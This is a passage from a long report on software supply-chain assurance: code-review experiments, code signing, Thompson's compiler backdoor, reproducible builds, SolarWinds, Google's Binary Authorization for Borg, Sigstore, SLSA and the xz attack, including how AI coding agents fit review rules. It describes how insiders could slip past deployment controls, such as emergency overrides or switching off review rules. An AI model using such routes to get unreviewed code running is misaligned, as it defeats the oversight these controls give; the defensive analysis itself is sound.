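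In 2022, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested the effect of instructions. They randomly assigned 150 people to four groups and gave them all the same 160 lines of Java, which registered users for a web service. The code contained two common vulnerabilities: it wrote users' passwords and email addresses into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old hash function for which attackers can produce two different inputs with the same hash.

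| Instruction | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the weak hash function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, using a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security problems, using a 7-item checklist written for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Reviewers given a sentence telling them to look for security problems found 54% of the flaws, about four and a half times the 12% found by reviewers without it. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues report that the instructed groups were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this is a ratio of odds. Adding a checklist had no significant further effect, even though each checklist contained items that pointed to the two flaws.

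The participants' explanations fit these numbers. Those who had no instruction and missed the password leak most often said they had concentrated on something else, such as the structure of the code. For the weak hash function, the most common reason was lack of knowledge. Three said that looking for it was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment. That participant showed the social shirking that Sagan feared among guards, despite having no evidence that anyone else would check the code.

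These percentages may not carry over to working teams. The group without instructions had only 33 members, and the 3% represents one person, who worked at a bank that had warned its staff about this kind of leak. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 did not finish it, and those who did were reading a stranger's code with nothing at stake. But the task was easier than real review in some ways, because the code was short and each flaw was visible in the lines on the screen. The researchers had also removed every other defect they could find, so we don't know whether reviewers who concentrate on security miss more defects of other kinds.

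Even so, the results suggest that the 40% miss rate used in the earlier two-reader example is optimistic for security flaws. Reviewers who were simply told to look for security problems missed the weak hash function 39% of the time. Reviewers without that instruction missed it 79% of the time and missed the password leak 97% of the time.

Studies of real projects are less discouraging, though their results conflict. Braz and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,000 open-source projects which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. They also cite research on Chromium that contradicted earlier findings that more reviews and reviewers make software safer. In another study they cite, only about 1% of Chromium's review comments concerned possible security flaws. A project that reviews more of its code may also be more careful in other ways, so researchers cannot easily isolate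 the effect of review.

All these studies concern accidental flaws or imitations of them. The best-known test with deliberate flaws is the University of Minnesota's experiment on the Linux kernel. According to SLSA, two-person review caught most but not all of the vulnerabilities that researchers tried to introduce.

Much of the evidence on checklists comes from students, according to a survey of earlier work by Braz and colleagues. In one study, undergraduates who used a checklist found more issues and raised half as many false alarms. Another study of students found no significant difference. Asking for security also had an effect in an earlier experiment, in which 40 computer science students programmed a system that stored passwords. Researchers told half of them to make it secure. Twelve of those 20 achieved some level of security, compared with none of the other 20. A later study of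 freelance developers also found a significant benefit, which makes it less likely that the effect is limited to students.

### Where reviewers are weak in large codebases

In a large codebase, nobody knows all the code and new changes arrive throughout the day. The studies suggest that six things weaken review under these conditions: large changes, fatigue, missing context, effects outside the lines shown, deference to trusted colleagues, and routine approval. Researchers have tested remedies for some of these much more thoroughly than for others.

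Large changes are the best-documented problem for reviewers. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reviewers made fewer useful comments as changes grew. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) includes any change of more than 500 lines in a list of warning signs that draws on earlier research into human reviewers. The evidence is correlational, and large changes may be harder to review for reasons besides their length. The usual remedy is to divide the work into small changes that each make sense alone, as Google strongly encourages its developers to do. But if an author splits a project into ten parts, each part may look harmless, and the reviewer of the tenth has to remember what the other nine did.

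The most familiar limits on the size and speed of code reviews come from SmartBear, which sells code-review software and derived them from a study of reviews at Cisco, the network-equipment maker. Programmers have repeated them ever since, often without citing the source. A typical version, in an unsigned note on Cacher, a site for sharing pieces of code, is to read fewer than 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, at less than 300 lines an hour, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. SmartBear had a commercial interest in frequent, small reviews. Figures of this kind are also based on the defects that reviewers found, when the total number of defects was unknown. Fagan's rate for systems code was half as fast, so both sources support reading slowly, but neither provides good grounds for a precise limit.

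The Cacher note also claims that reviewers find far fewer defects in changes whose authors have added explanations. It assumes that writing the explanations makes authors check their own work. But the explanations might also have primed the reviewers to look less carefully, like the nurses in the hospital study. A count of reported defects cannot distinguish between the two possibilities.

Fagan limited sessions to two hours because of fatigue. Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, found that reviewers commented less on files that appeared later in a change, and were more likely to miss a defect in the last file than in the first. Interruptions may matter as well. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, people with longer interruptions found the password leak less often, but the length of the interruption had no clear effect on whether they found the weak hash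 function. Short sessions remain the best-supported remedy, though the evidence is mostly observational. Given the effect of position, it would also be sensible to put the riskiest file first or to have two reviewers start at opposite ends of the change, and either would take little effort to try.

The best-supported remedy for missing context is to choose a reviewer who already knows the code. Support comes from the survey at Microsoft and from two studies, cited by Sadowski and colleagues, in which such reviewers gave more useful comments. Google's review tool suggests people who have recently edited or reviewed the same files, and the company normally requires approval from an owner of those files. It also helps if the author describes what changed and why, although some of Microsoft's programmers found descriptions incomplete or misleading. Choosing reviewers who know the code leaves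 little room for random assignment, because only two or three people may know any given part.

A reviewer may understand every line of a change and still miss its effect on code that the change does not touch. The experiments did not measure this weakness, because Braz and her colleagues made sure that participants could find each flaw in the code on the screen. Fagan addressed it by inviting the programmers responsible for connected parts of the system and keeping the design documents in the room. His full inspection is therefore the closest thing to a tested remedy, with reported detection rates of two thirds and 82%, but few teams would accept the effort for every change. Google relies on automation instead. Before a developer can merge a change, its systems run related tests, and a failure blocks the change unless the developer explicitly overrides it. These tests can reveal effects in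 distant parts of the program only if somebody thought to test for them.

Deference has received much less attention. Zhong and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when one reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes, since relying on the same person may narrow the range of views. This rule flags a risk but gives little indication of how many defects reviewers miss as a result. The experiments can't show this either, because participants had no relationship with the author and so no reason to trust or fear them. In a real team, a junior engineer reviewing a respected colleague's code might well miss more than the participants did. Many teams at Google assign reviews in rotation, and Fagan preferred a moderator from an unrelated project to keep the process objective. Either practice should weaken deference, but none of these researchers tested whether it leads reviewers to find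 more defects. Rotation also conflicts with the advice to choose the reviewer who knows the files best.

Telling reviewers what to look for is the remedy for routine approval, and it has stronger experimental support than the remedies for the other weaknesses. In the 2022 results, reviewers without this instruction missed the weak hash function 79% of the time, compared with 39% for reviewers who received it. At those rates, two uninstructed reviewers would both miss the flaw about 62% of the time even if they worked independently, and it would take about four of them to match one instructed reviewer. For flaws that people can recognise but do not think to look for, giving reviewers a more specific request therefore takes far less effort than adding another approver.

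The participants received that request only once, for a single change. An engineer who sees the same sentence above every pull request may soon stop noticing it, and nobody has shown that the effect survives months of repetition. An organisation could test this by copying the experimenters and occasionally planting a known flaw in a change that can never reach production, then counting how many of its reviewers notice it.

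## Code signing and the limits of a valid signature, 1984–2020

Even a review that catches every flaw covers only the source code, while computers run the program built from it. Someone could alter or replace that program after the review. Code signing makes such a change detectable only if it happens after the signing.

### From a hash to a verified program

Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018), in *Security Considerations for Code Signing*, a white paper from NIST and the US National Security Agency, divide the work among three roles. The developer writes and builds the code, the signer looks after the private key, and the verifier is the software on the receiving machine that checks the signature. A typical release goes through these steps:

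1. The signer generates a private key and a matching public key on a well-protected device.
2. The signer sends the public key to a certification authority, an organisation that confirms the signer's identity and issues a certificate. The certificate is itself a signed statement that this public key belongs to this signer.
3. The developer submits the finished program, and the signer confirms that the developer is allowed to request a signature.
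4. The signing system hashes the program and signs the hash with the private key.
5. The organisation distributes the program together with the signature and the certificate.
6. Before installing or running the program, the verifier uses the public key to check the signature against the file it received.
7. The verifier also checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate for signing code, that the certificate is in date, and that nobody has revoked it.

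The verifier decides which authorities to trust by using trust anchors, which are public keys already stored on the machine. Anyone who can add a trust anchor can make the machine accept their software, so Cooper and colleagues want changes to trust anchors tightly controlled. But they advise against making anchors permanent, because if the matching private key leaked, the owner could not stop the machine from trusting it. An organisation that signs software only for its own servers can install its public key on them directly, without using an authority. It must then protect the private key especially well, because replacing it is difficult.

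### Protecting and revoking keys

Anyone who obtains the private key can sign any file in the organisation's name. Cooper and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that does the signing itself so the key never has to leave it. They also recommend isolating the signing system from the rest of the network and keeping logs that an intruder cannot overwrite. The people who run the system should not be the ones who submit code to it, and organisations should consider requiring two people to approve each signing. Developers who sign test versions every day should use a separate key.

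A hardware module makes the key hard to steal but does not prevent its misuse. If an intruder takes over a computer that is allowed to request signatures, the module will sign the intruder's files too.

After a signing key is stolen, the certification authority can revoke its certificate, and verifiers that check for revocation will stop accepting it. Cooper and colleagues warn that some systems have only limited means of revocation. Revocation can also do a lot of damage, because the same key may have signed years of good software.

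Timestamps reduce that damage. When an organisation signs a program, an independent timestamp authority adds the time and its own signature. If a thief copies the signing key on 1 June, verifiers can still accept programs timestamped in March and reject anything timestamped after the theft, because the thief cannot get an honest authority to backdate a file. This depends on the organisation knowing when the theft happened. If the thief had actually copied the key in February, verifiers would still accept whatever the thief signed before June.

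A signature also remains valid after somebody finds a flaw in the program, so an attacker can offer a server an old version with a known weakness and it will pass the signature check. Cooper and colleagues suggest preventing this by including the version number in the signed data and having the verifier refuse anything that is not newer than the installed version. The drawback is that an organisation that wants to undo a bad update has to release the old program again under a higher version number.

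### Commits, releases and running programs

Anyone can type another person's name into a commit's author field. Engineers can make it harder to impersonate a colleague by signing individual commits with their own keys. But the signature covers only source code and does not show that anyone else has read the change.

A release signature covers what an organisation or project distributes, which may be source code or a finished program. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) gives the example of a version of the Linux kernel signed by its creator, Linus Torvalds. Most users never see the source and install a program that someone else built from it.

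When an operating system loads a program, it can check the signature made at release and refuse to start the program if the check fails. The check does not cover settings that the program reads later, or changes that an intruder makes to the program in memory. It also would not have helped Knight Capital, whose eighth server was running an outdated program that Knight itself had installed.

Binary allowlisting lets a machine run only the programs on an approved list, whereas traditional antivirus software blocks known threats and allows everything else. An allowlist can identify programs by hash, which admits only one exact file but means that every update needs a new entry. It can also identify them by signer, which lets updates through automatically but also admits any harmful file that the signer signs. Neither method gives complete protection, because many approved programs can run scripts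 that the list may not cover.

Cooper and colleagues describe devices that accept only apps that an app store has vetted to some extent and signed with its own key. Developers of ordinary desktop software instead sign it with their own certificates. The maker of the operating system does not vet it, and the user or administrator may have to decide whether to trust the developer.

### What a valid signature proves

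A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular private key signed exactly the bytes being checked, provided that the hash function is sound and the verifier has the right public key.

CASC's *Code Signing* (2016), a guide from an industry group of certification authorities, describes signing as a guarantee that nobody has altered the code "since it was signed". A signature therefore gives no protection against changes made before signing. It does not prove that the code is safe, since a signer can sign harmful code by mistake or on purpose. It also does not prove that the program matches the source code the organisation published or reviewed.

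A signature is evidence of review only if the signer reviews code before signing it. Cooper and colleagues recommend that organisations do this, and one that always does has good reason to treat its own signatures as proof of approval. Outsiders have to trust that the review took place, because a signature on unreviewed code looks the same. In January 2018, Cooper and colleagues also warned that intruders in a company's development systems could get malicious code signed. Attackers did this to SolarWinds about two years later.

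### Why reading the source is not enough

A customer who ignores the signature, reads every line of the source code and builds the program herself can still be deceived. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The problem he described lies in the compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute. Unix's C compiler was itself written in C, so programmers used the existing compiler to build each new version.

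Thompson began with a harmless example. He wanted the compiler to accept a new symbol for the vertical tab, character number 11. At first he had to write the number 11 in the compiler's source. Once he had built a compiler that could translate the symbol, he could replace the number in the source with the symbol. Every later version still translated it correctly, although the number no longer appeared in the source. The compiler's behaviour now depended partly on the older compiler that had built it.

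A malicious change can persist in a compiler after it has been deleted from the source code. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled Unix's login program. He also made it add both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of the compiler, and then deleted them from the source. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but rebuilding it with his compiler would produce another altered compiler.

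Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code, and that trusting the people who wrote the code may matter more. He had read of the idea in an Air Force study of Multics, an earlier operating system. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) identifies the study as a 1974 report by Karger and Schell. According to Wheeler's earlier paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, and nobody there detected it. The compiler was never released outside the company.

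Thompson's argument shows only that reading source code is not sufficient. The attack requires control of the victim's compiler, and it stops working if the compiler changes so much that the hidden code no longer recognises it. Wheeler thinks a determined attacker could overcome that difficulty, and that control over every system built with a popular compiler would be worth the effort. But Thompson's conclusion depends on the customer having no independent way to check what the compiler produces, and researchers have since developed two ways to do this.

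### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Several people can then build a program independently and compare the hashes of their files with the hash of the version that the supplier distributes. If the supplier's build machine has added something, the hash of the supplier's version will differ from the others.

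Ordinary builds often fail this test for innocent reasons. Lamb and Zacchiroli report that the most common cause by far is that build tools write the current date into the file. Tools may also record the build folder's name, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Programmers can fix these problems by removing the date or using a fixed one, recording relative folder names, and sorting the files. But they have to find each problem first, and the comparison shows only that two files differ. The Reproducible Builds project therefore wrote diffoscope, a tool that unpacks two files and displays their differences in readable form.

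The project started in 2014 with Debian, a large collection of free software based on Linux. Debian's automated system builds every package twice, in environments that differ in more than 30 ways, including a clock set 18 months ahead for the second build. By 2021, over 95% of the more than 30,000 packages in Debian's development branch could pass this test. That is impressive for such a varied collection, and it means people can check these packages, but it doesn't show whether they do. *Lila* (2026), a paper about a tool for monitoring reproducibility, reports that unintended variation is still a problem for software in general.

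Comparing builds requires several conditions:

- The builders have access to the source code, and agree on its exact version and on the tools.
- The build has no remaining sources of variation.
- Attackers do not control too many of the builders. Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that if builders disagree, users might trust the hash that more than half of them report.
- Someone actually compares the hashes before running the program, and refuses it if they differ.

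The majority rule has the same weakness as a second code reviewer. If five builders run the same operating system with the same flaw, an attacker who can take over one can probably take over three. Lamb and Zacchiroli acknowledged in 2021 that nobody had a practical system for reaching such a consensus. Builders could already sign a document stating which source and environment had produced which hash, an early form of the attestations that later systems standardised.

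Reproducible builds alone also do not detect Thompson's attack, because the builders agree to use the same compiler. If that compiler contains his hidden change, they will all produce the same compromised program and the hashes will match.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's method handles that case by using a second compiler. The programmer Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler worked out the details, tested it and proved that it works under stated assumptions.

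Suppose we suspect a compiler, A, and have the source code, s, that supposedly produced it. We also have an unrelated compiler, T. Write c(s, T) for the program we get by compiling s with T. In the simplest case, where A's supplier used A's own source to build it, we proceed as follows:

1. Check that A can reproduce itself, so that c(s, A) is identical to A. Wheeler found that this often fails, because organisations do not record everything needed to repeat a build.
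2. Compile s with T. The result, c(s, T), will not be identical to A, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But it should behave as A is supposed to behave, since it comes from the same source.
3. Use this new compiler to compile s again, which gives c(s, c(s, T)).
4. Compare the result with A, bit by bit.

If A contains no hidden change, A and the new compiler behave identically, so they produce identical files from the same input and the comparison succeeds. If A contains a hidden change, the file from step 3 will lack it, because A was not used in steps 2 and 3. The same reasoning applies when an older compiler built A, but T first compiles the source of that older compiler.

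A mismatch does not prove an attack, since it may only mean that one of the method's assumptions is false. The main ones are:

- T contains nothing that would affect this particular test. It may be slow, or even malicious in other ways.
- T interprets the language as s requires, including any non-standard features.
- The compiler that s describes always gives the same output for the same input, and the testers use the same settings throughout.
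- The testers can trust the machines they use, the program that compares the files, and their copies of A and s.

Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small C compiler, two small Lisp compilers (one maliciously corrupted), and GCC, a large compiler used in industry.

Wheeler's test moves the trust from A to T, but trusting T for one test is much easier than trusting a single compiler for everything. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to put a matching hidden change in both A and T. The testers can make this harder by choosing a T that is much older than A, runs on different hardware or has never been public, and by repeating the test with several compilers. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source. This restores the value of code review, but someone still has to read the source.

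Few users would run this test themselves. Wheeler suggests that trusted organisations could run it and publish the hashes of compilers that pass, which would work even for compilers whose source is secret.

### SolarWinds, 2019–2020

SolarWinds' best-known product, Orion, helps organisations manage their computer networks, and customers often gave it extensive access to them. On 12 December 2020, the company learned that its customers had been attacked through Orion. Attackers had inserted malicious code into the software. The code, known as SUNBURST, could give them access to customers' systems.

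SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, from January 2021, gives a timeline of the attack. The October 2019 release of Orion contained modifications that seemed to test whether the attackers could insert code into a build. The attackers began inserting SUNBURST on 20 February 2020 and removed it in June. Two customers had reported problems that, in hindsight, may have been related. SolarWinds investigated one report with the customer and two outside security companies, but they did not find the malicious code.

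A few months later, SolarWinds reported that the attackers had inserted the code in its automated build environment and had not modified its source code repository. Reviewers therefore had no chance to see it. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reports that the malicious file was "signed by the legitimate SolarWinds code signing certificate", so customers who checked the signature would have found it valid.

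Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimated that the attackers used it to hack fewer than 100. The company based this estimate on a sample of internet traffic records and had an interest in a low number, though it said government estimates were consistent with its own. Some customers were safe because they ran Orion on servers without internet access, where the malicious code could not contact the attackers. CISA found that the attackers had other ways into victims' networks, so the estimate doesn't cover the whole campaign.

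Neither investigators from two outside companies nor the customers' signature checks detected the change, but the published accounts make it possible to work out how other controls would have performed.

| Control | Would it have detected the change? |
|---|---|
| Code review | No. The change was not in the repository. |
| Keeping the signing key in hardware | No. The attackers did not need a copy of the key, because SolarWinds signed their file. |
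| Allowlisting by signer | No. SolarWinds was an approved signer. |
| Allowlisting by hash | No, if the customer took the hash from SolarWinds' own release. |
| Diverse double-compiling of the compiler | Probably not. SolarWinds traced the change to a separate tool in the build environment. |
| Rebuilding from the reviewed source on a separate machine and comparing the results | Yes, if the build was reproducible and the attackers did not control both machines. |

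SolarWinds could have detected the attackers' test in October 2019, four months before they inserted SUNBURST, by independently rebuilding Orion on a second machine. Customers could not have done this because they did not have Orion's source code. The second machine would have needed separate passwords and administrators, because SolarWinds found that the attackers had stolen credentials and had access to its development environment for at least nine months before the test, probably long enough to find a second build machine on the same network.

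On 13 December 2020, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect affected Orion products, and in April 2021 the US government attributed the SolarWinds attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The following month, President Biden issued Executive Order 14028 on improving federal cybersecurity. The attack partly prompted the order, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*.

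SolarWinds began building its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and comparing the results. An attacker who wants to tamper with a build now has to do so in all three environments. But if someone merges a harmful change into the repository, all three builds will contain it, and comparing them won't reveal it.

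## Provenance: tying running code to a reviewed change, 2013–2026

SolarWinds can compare three builds to confirm that a program matches its source code, but this does not show that anyone reviewed that version of the source. The review record stays in the repository, and nothing connects it to the finished program. Provenance provides this connection through a statement that the build service writes and signs when it produces the program. The statement gives the program's hash and the exact source version used. A server that receives the program can then look up who approved that source version, and refuse to run the program if nobody did.

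### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has used a check of this kind, called Binary Authorization for Borg, since about 2013. It automatically checks the containers, or packaged programs, that Google runs on its servers through a system called Borg. According to Google Cloud, the company starts more than 4 billion containers a week. The check is meant to limit insider risk, which Google (2019) defines to include an outsider who uses an employee's stolen credentials.

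Google checks the program as well as the person who deploys it. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust*, which introduced a version of the check for customers, gives the example of a developer who accidentally releases a test program.

Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how this works. Each service at Google has its own identity, which it uses to prove to other services that it may read their data. The service's owners write a policy for what may run under that identity. By default, the policy has three requirements:

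- Signed provenance links the program to source code that people can read. Google keeps that source for at least 18 months, even if the engineer never merged it.
- The source comes from a specified place in Google's repository, where most changes need approval from at least one engineer other than the author.
- Any settings supplied when the program starts have gone through the same process as the code.

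If the program meets the policy, Borg starts it with the credentials for that identity. Otherwise, Borg does not start it, even if the employee who made the request is authorised to run the service.

A Google engineer who wants the service she runs to leak users' data cannot use a modified program built on her own machine, because Borg will not start it without provenance from Google's build system. If she uses the official build system on code she has not merged, the provenance will show that. She cannot get around this with command-line settings or policy edits, because those need review too. Interfering with a build in progress is difficult because Google isolates the build system from the employees who use it. She would have to recruit or deceive a colleague, or use the emergency override.

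The default policy checks that the code came from the right place, which Google Cloud says "generally implies" that someone reviewed it. It does not look for a record of the review.

Google Cloud acknowledges other gaps. Google does not apply the same review controls to every change outside developers make to the open-source code it uses. Services without access to sensitive data may have looser policies, and a few have approved exceptions. Some work does not suit human review before deployment, and one of Google Cloud's two examples is iterative development of machine learning code. Google uses other controls for such work, but the document does not describe them. An AI developer that copied the system would therefore have to design its own controls for much of its research.

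### Emergency exceptions

During an outage, engineers may need to run a fix that nobody has reviewed. The check might also fail and block every deployment. Google therefore allows a developer to override the check with an emergency flag and a written justification. The system logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service.

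The override lets an unreviewed program run and relies on a notification to detect it. The program may already be running with the service's credentials by the time anyone reads the notification. The risk of being noticed may deter an employee, but an outsider with a stolen account may need only a few minutes. An organisation could require a second person to approve the override, but repairs would then take longer when no colleague is awake.

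Google also checks running jobs against the current policies at least once a day. The check finds jobs that started through the emergency procedure and are still running, as well as jobs that no longer comply because their owners have tightened the policy. It alerts the service's owners but leaves the response to them, so an emergency exception could last a long time if they ignored the alerts.

### in-toto's record of each step

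Google could build all this into one system because most of its teams share a repository, a build system and a way of deploying. Other organisations combine tools from many suppliers, so they need a common way to record what each tool did. in-toto, a framework that began at New York University, provides one.

In in-toto's original design, the project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps a release must go through and who may perform each one. The person or machine that performs a step signs a record containing the hashes of the files that went in and the files that came out. Before installing the release, the recipient's software checks that an authorised party signed each record and that the hashes match from one step to the next. If someone changes the files between review and build, the hashes differ and the check fails.

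These records do not prove that a step did what it was supposed to do. A compromised build machine can record the correct hashes of the source it received and the harmful program it produced. A layout can guard against this by requiring two separate machines to produce the same build result, but this works only if the build is reproducible.

The in-toto project later defined a more general format for attestations, which are signed statements about an artifact. Each attestation identifies its subject by hash, names the kind of claim, and gives the details. SLSA recommends this format for provenance. It treats in-toto as a neutral way to express supply chain information and specifies what that information must include.

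### Sigstore's short-lived keys and public log

An attestation is worth no more than the key that signed it, and organisations find it hard to keep a signing key safe for years. Sigstore, a free service that open-source developers launched in 2021, lets them sign without keeping one. It works as follows:

1. The signer's software generates a new pair of keys.
2. The signer proves their identity to Sigstore by logging in to an existing account. An automated build can instead present a token from the service it runs on, which identifies the repository and the build recipe.
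3. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity and expires after ten minutes.
4. The software signs the file, records the signature and certificate in a public log, and discards the private key.

The verifier checks the signature, the identity in the certificate, and evidence that signing took place before the certificate expired. The signing key is not kept, so an attacker who breaks in later cannot steal it.

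An attacker can still sign files with Sigstore by taking over the account that proves the signer's identity. The attacker's certificates will be genuine, but each signature leaves an entry in Sigstore's log. Maintainers who see a signature there in their name that they did not make will know that someone has impersonated them. If an ordinary signing key were stolen, they might not find out until a victim complained.

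Sigstore's log is useful only if its operator cannot alter it undetected. Sigstore hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results together in pairs until a single value remains. Changing any old entry would change that final value, so people who have saved it can check that later versions of the log only add entries to the earlier one. Checking that one entry is present requires one hash for each round of pairing, or about 30 in a log of a billion entries. An operator could still show different logs to different people, so people monitoring the log need to compare the values they receive.

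A verifier also has to know whose signature to expect. Anyone with an account can get a valid certificate, so a rule that accepts any valid Sigstore signature would accept an attacker's. A public log exposes unexpected signatures only if somebody monitors it. It can also reveal the names of private projects, which a company may not want to publish. SLSA suggests timestamps where a public log is not appropriate.

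### The levels of SLSA v1.2

SLSA grew partly out of Google's system. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025, grades the build and the source separately, so a program from a well-protected build service can get a high build grade even if nobody reviewed its code. An earlier version used a single scale from 1 to 4, which is why some summaries number the levels differently.

| Level | Main requirement | What it adds |
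|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | Nothing |
| Build L1 | Provenance exists, though perhaps unsigned | Helps to catch mistakes; easy to forge |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Exposes changes made after the build |
| Build L3 | The service isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Protects against tampering during the build |
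| Source L1 | The organisation uses version control | Identifies each version exactly |
| Source L2 | The history is permanent, with signed records of who changed what and when | Stops people from erasing or rewriting changes |
| Source L3 | The source control system continuously enforces the organisation's own rules | Stops people from skipping required steps, such as tests |
| Source L4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on a protected branch | Stops one person from changing the code alone |

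SLSA requires two-party review only at its highest source level. It defines a trusted person as a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. If the author is a trusted person, one other trusted person must review the change; otherwise, two trusted people must review it.

SLSA allows a trusted person to use a pseudonym, so nobody on the project needs to know their legal name. Many open-source developers use pseudonyms, and according to SLSA, an account's history and behaviour often matter more to a project than a legal name.

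By these definitions, an AI agent that writes code is not a trusted person, and its changes would need two human reviewers. However, an organisation may grant a permanent exception to a "trusted robot", an automated system whose identity and code no single person can influence. SLSA's examples are programs that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates dependencies. A coding agent that does whatever one engineer asks poorly fits the purpose of that definition. The exception is also hard to reconcile with SLSA's recommendations that two people review robots' changes and that projects remove exceptions from review rules. In SLSA's example of the risk, a project requires review for everything except documentation, and an attacker submits a harmful program disguised as a documentation file.

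An administrator might switch off the review rule, merge a change and switch the rule back on. To address this, SLSA requires controls to stay in force continuously. If a control lapses, the organisation can only claim it again from a new starting point, and the source control system's records must show this. An administrator of the source control system itself could falsify those records, so under SLSA, verifiers should trust only systems that restrain their own administrators.

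The specification lets each source control system choose the format of its review records, which makes the records harder to compare. It does define a short summary in which the system certifies the level that a source version meets, but the levels listed for that summary stop at Source L3, apparently through an oversight. A verifier that requires two-party review therefore needs to find evidence of it in an additional claim in the summary or in the detailed records.

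SLSA does not protect against collusion, deceived reviewers, careless approvals, flaws in the source control software, or a producer who sets out to harm its own users. Build L3 also assumes that nobody has taken over the build platform, as attackers did at SolarWinds.

A program's SLSA level does not cover its dependencies. SLSA rates each artifact separately because otherwise no project could reach a level until all its dependencies had, and work would have to start with the least risky parts. A program at the top of both scales can therefore include a library that nobody reviewed. A future SLSA track is expected to address dependencies.

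### A deployment policy at work

The engineer who edited the scoring program at the start of this report has now merged her change, and the build service has produced a new program. The training cluster receives it with two signed attestations. One, from the build service, gives the program's hash, the source version and the build settings. The other, from the source control system, gives the same source version, its author and the two colleagues who approved it.

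Before the cluster starts the program, a policy checker goes through these steps:

1. Verify the signature on the build attestation, and check that the signer is a build service the company trusts.
2. Compute the hash of the program, and check that it equals the hash in the build attestation.
3. Check that the source came from the main branch of the company's training repository, and that the build used the standard settings and no others.
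4. Find the review attestation for exactly that source version, and verify that the source control system signed it.
5. Count the trusted people who approved the final version, leaving out the author. Require at least two.

The first three steps follow SLSA's instructions for verifying a program. The last two depend on the company's own source control system. Requiring two approvers besides the author is stricter than Source L4, which counts the author as one of the two people.

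Suppose that four programs arrive, with hashes shortened to four characters:

| Program | Hash of the file | Hash in the build attestation | Builder | Approvals | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7c1e | 7c1e | Company build service | 2 | Accept |
| B | 90ab | 90ab | Company build service | 1 | Reject at step 5: an approval is missing |
| C | 3d52 | 3d52 | An engineer's workstation | 2 | Reject at step 1: the builder is unknown |
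| D | e8f0 | 7c1e | Company build service | 2 | Reject at step 2: the hashes do not match |

The checker rejects program C because only the engineer can vouch for what happened on the workstation where it was built. The engineer may still have used properly reviewed code, and the program may work perfectly. The checker also rejects program D, which arrived with program A's attestations, whether it is a malicious replacement or just a damaged download.

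The checker has to confirm that the source version is the same in both attestations, because nothing else appears in both. If it confirmed only that the program had a valid build attestation and that some change had two approvals, an attacker could present the approvals for a harmless change alongside a program built from a different change.

Like a signature check, the policy does not verify that the code is correct, and it will accept an outdated program unless it sets a minimum version. Anyone who can edit the policy can make it accept any program. SLSA suggests that changes to such policies might need two people, and Google reviews its policies the same way it reviews code.

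### xz Utils, 2024

xz Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. For years, Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox, a programmer, reconstructed what happened to it in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful improvements in October 2021. The following spring, other people, whose email addresses mostly appear nowhere else, started complaining about slow progress and pressing Collin to hand over to a new maintainer. Tan could merge changes directly by the end of 2022, and published a first release in March 2023.

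In February and March 2024, Tan published two releases of xz that could give an attacker control of some Linux servers. Freund (2024) revealed the attack on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, after investigating slow logins and other odd behaviour on his own machines. By then, the harmful releases had reached test versions of the Linux systems Debian and Fedora.

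Linux distributions usually build xz from a source archive that its maintainers publish. The archives for the two backdoored releases differed from the public repository, and Collin confirmed that Tan had created and signed both. The repository contained some of the harmful material, but only the archives contained the code that triggered it. Freund wrote that people who built xz directly from the repository would not get the backdoor.

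The signatures on the archives were valid. Persson wrote on a Fedora mailing list that Fedora's package had included Tan's public key since May 2023 and that the recent archives were apparently signed with it. Persson could not tell whether Tan had been planning the attack all along or was an honest developer whose key someone had stolen, and a signature check gives the same result in both cases.

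Provenance would have exposed the difference between the archive and the repository. SLSA treats an archive of source code as a built package, because someone has to assemble it. If the Linux distributors had accepted only archives that a trusted build service had built from the public repository, they would have rejected Tan's archive. For this to work, xz would have had to publish provenance and the distributors would have had to check it. Some projects made a simpler change after the discovery. Arch Linux, for example, began building xz directly from the repository.

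Provenance probably would not have stopped Tan altogether. As a maintainer, Tan could have put the trigger into the repository and let an uncompromised build service produce the archive, which would then have had accurate provenance. But the trigger would have been public, with a permanent record of who added it, so discovery would have been more likely if somebody looked.

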